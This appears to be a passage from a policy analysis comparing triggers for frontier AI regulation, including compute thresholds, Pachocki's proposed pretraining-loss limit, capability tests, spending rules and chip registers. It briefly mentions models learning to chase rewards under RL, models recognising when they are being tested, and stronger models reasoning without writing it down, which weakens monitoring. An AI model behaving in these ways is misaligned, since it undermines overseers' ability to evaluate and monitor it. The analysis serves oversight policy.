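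This worries backslashN because some proposals for international agreements depend on monitoring every cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. One of them, Plan A, would let developers publish better algorithms on the assumption that nobody outside the monitored clusters has the chips to exploit them. The less compute a frontier model takes, the more clusters inspectors have to watch. Everyone else may then be held back mainly by not knowing the leading companies' methods, which those companies mostly keep secret.

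Training over many sites weakens the assumption that large runs happen in a few visible places. This matters less when one company owns all the sites, because the company still has to add up the run's operations and has the records to do so. A run with many independent participants is harder to catch, because no single data center looks unusual and the organiser may be the only one who knows the total.

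The largest such run by known compute, Covenant-72B, reached only about a twentieth of the EU's upper threshold and less than a two-hundredth of the American one. The next table shows when such runs would reach each threshold if they grew at either of the two rates seen so far, starting from March 2026.

| Growth per year | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold, as between 2024 and 2026 | Early 2028 | Mid-2029 |
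| Twentyfold, as between 2020 and 2025 | Spring 2027 | End of 2027 |

The slower rate is more plausible because organisers have had trouble finding enough chips. So for now, capable models trained below the threshold in ordinary data centers are a much bigger gap for a regulator than training runs over the internet. That could change within a few years, and sooner if participants in those runs learn to train as efficiently as Anthropic does.

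### A limit on pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different yardstick, the loss that a model reaches in pretraining. Loss here is the average surprise at each token of a text that the model hasn't trained on:

loss = −(1 / T) × sum of ln(probability the model gave to the actual token)

T is the number of tokens. Perplexity, the other common form of the measure, is e raised to the loss. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on text from OpenAI's internal codebase. GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 means a perplexity of 2.7, equivalent on average to choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

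Pachocki wrote that a model with a loss of about 0.76 had begun to solve open mathematics problems, and that OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.7. He wants developers to agree not to go below a set loss until they can monitor AI better, for instance with a successor to today's methods of reading a model's written reasoning. He thinks AI could bring fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he did not name a first limit or a date.

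Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects gains in training efficiency. If a developer finds a method that makes pretraining ten times as efficient, a run with the same compute reaches a lower loss. For this reason, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity, considers loss better than compute alone. The blogger thezvi quotes the comment in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Developers also know the loss during a run, so they could stop at an agreed value.

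Comparing models from different developers is harder because each developer cuts text into tokens differently. Suppose one developer cuts a 4,000-byte text into 1,000 tokens and its model has a loss of 0.8 per token, while another cuts it into 800 longer tokens and its model has a loss of 1.0. The total surprise is 800 for both models, or 0.29 bits per byte, even though the second has a higher loss per token. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested bits per byte as a common unit. Microsoft could already compare its MAI-2 model directly with OpenAI's because it used the same tokens and had access to OpenAI's own test text, on which MAI-2 scored 0.819. Most developers don't have that access.

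Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply and agreed that loss helps forecast a model's strength after pretraining. He objected to using it alone as a limit because it doesn't account for RL. By his figures, a limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. The blogger thezvi notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and began to fall quickly only with GPT-5.3. A loss limit would therefore have missed most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025, but would be much more informative about 2026 models.

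Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining could push developers towards more RL, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated tests, models with larger pretraining showed less misaligned behaviour, with scores of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This evidence is weak because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Kaplan gave some support to Pachocki's worry about monitoring, agreeing that models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down.

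Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that developers could game the measure. A model that gave no probability to the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily notice this trick, but they might disagree about whether a new way of splitting text or a new training objective counts as cheating.

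They worry more that companies would keep discovering better methods without using them. If someone stole those methods or a company broke the agreement, capabilities could jump. They would therefore limit research on pretraining methods too. They favour Pachocki's proposal even without that limit, because a delay gives everyone more time to prepare and the participants could improve a flawed standard later.

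### Tests, spending and chip registers

Regulators could also use measures that don't depend on how a developer trained a model.

| Trigger | What it measures | When it is known | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used to make the model | Before training | Better methods and RL add capability but few operations |
| Pretraining loss | How well the model predicts text | During pretraining | It ignores RL and is hard to compare between developers |
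| Capability tests | What the finished model can do | After training | Tests take time, and weak ones understate ability |
| Revenue or spending | Size of the developer | At any time | A small developer may have a powerful model |
| Register of chips or clusters | Computing capacity | Before training | Capacity doesn't show what the chips are doing |

Capability tests come closest to measuring what regulators want to know. A threshold of 145 on Anthropic's index would have caught o3 but not GPT-4.5, while a loss limit would have done the reverse. But a developer can't be sure of the score before training, and a low score may mean only that the testers gave the model poor tools or too few tokens. Tests also become too easy as models improve, and METR found its expanded set of tasks nearly saturated within weeks.

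Tests may also come too late. According to METR, Anthropic's faster progress came from models that it used internally and hadn't released. Testing only before release would have missed that use. Kaplan therefore suggests that developers wait before using a new frontier model to build its successor. He would combine this with capability tests, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors based at the company.

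Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. These measures could have shown the acceleration that the size of training runs did not show. They depend on information from the developer, so Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations verify them.

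*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes attaching duties to developers instead of models, based for example on their spending on AI research. The state laws already do this in part, because their strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A spending rule would cover a company like OpenAI, which spent about $8 billion on computing for research and training in 2025, no matter how few operations each training run used. It would also cover models used only inside the company. But a spending threshold of $500 million would miss the developer of the example model, whose computing bill might be $60 million. It would also catch a large company whose models are all harmless, unless the rule also set criteria for the models themselves.

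Governments can check chip registers before a run begins and without the developer's cooperation. But the 2023 executive order set its reporting threshold for clusters at 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of 16,000 H100s could do 10^26 operations in six months with a peak speed of only 1.6×10^19 operations per second, which is below that threshold. A threshold low enough to catch such a cluster would also cover many that only answer users' questions. Inspectors would then need to ask the operators what each cluster was doing, so they would again depend on the operators' records.

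### Setting the line according to what follows

How much a mistake matters depends on what happens to a model above the threshold. If its developer only has to notify a regulator and run some tests, wrongly including a harmless model creates little extra work, but missing a capable one may leave a serious incident unreported. That favours a low threshold with light duties, and stricter duties for models that do well on capability tests. Pachocki's limit would stop a developer from training a better model at all, so a poor measure would do more damage.

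The EU is closer to such a system than the American states are, because it has two compute thresholds and the Commission can extend the heavier duties to models that fall below the upper threshold but are as capable as those above it. The Commission still has to find these models, but their developers must at least keep documents that it can request. The three state laws have no lower threshold, so a developer whose models all stay below 10^26 operations has no duties under them, however capable the models are.
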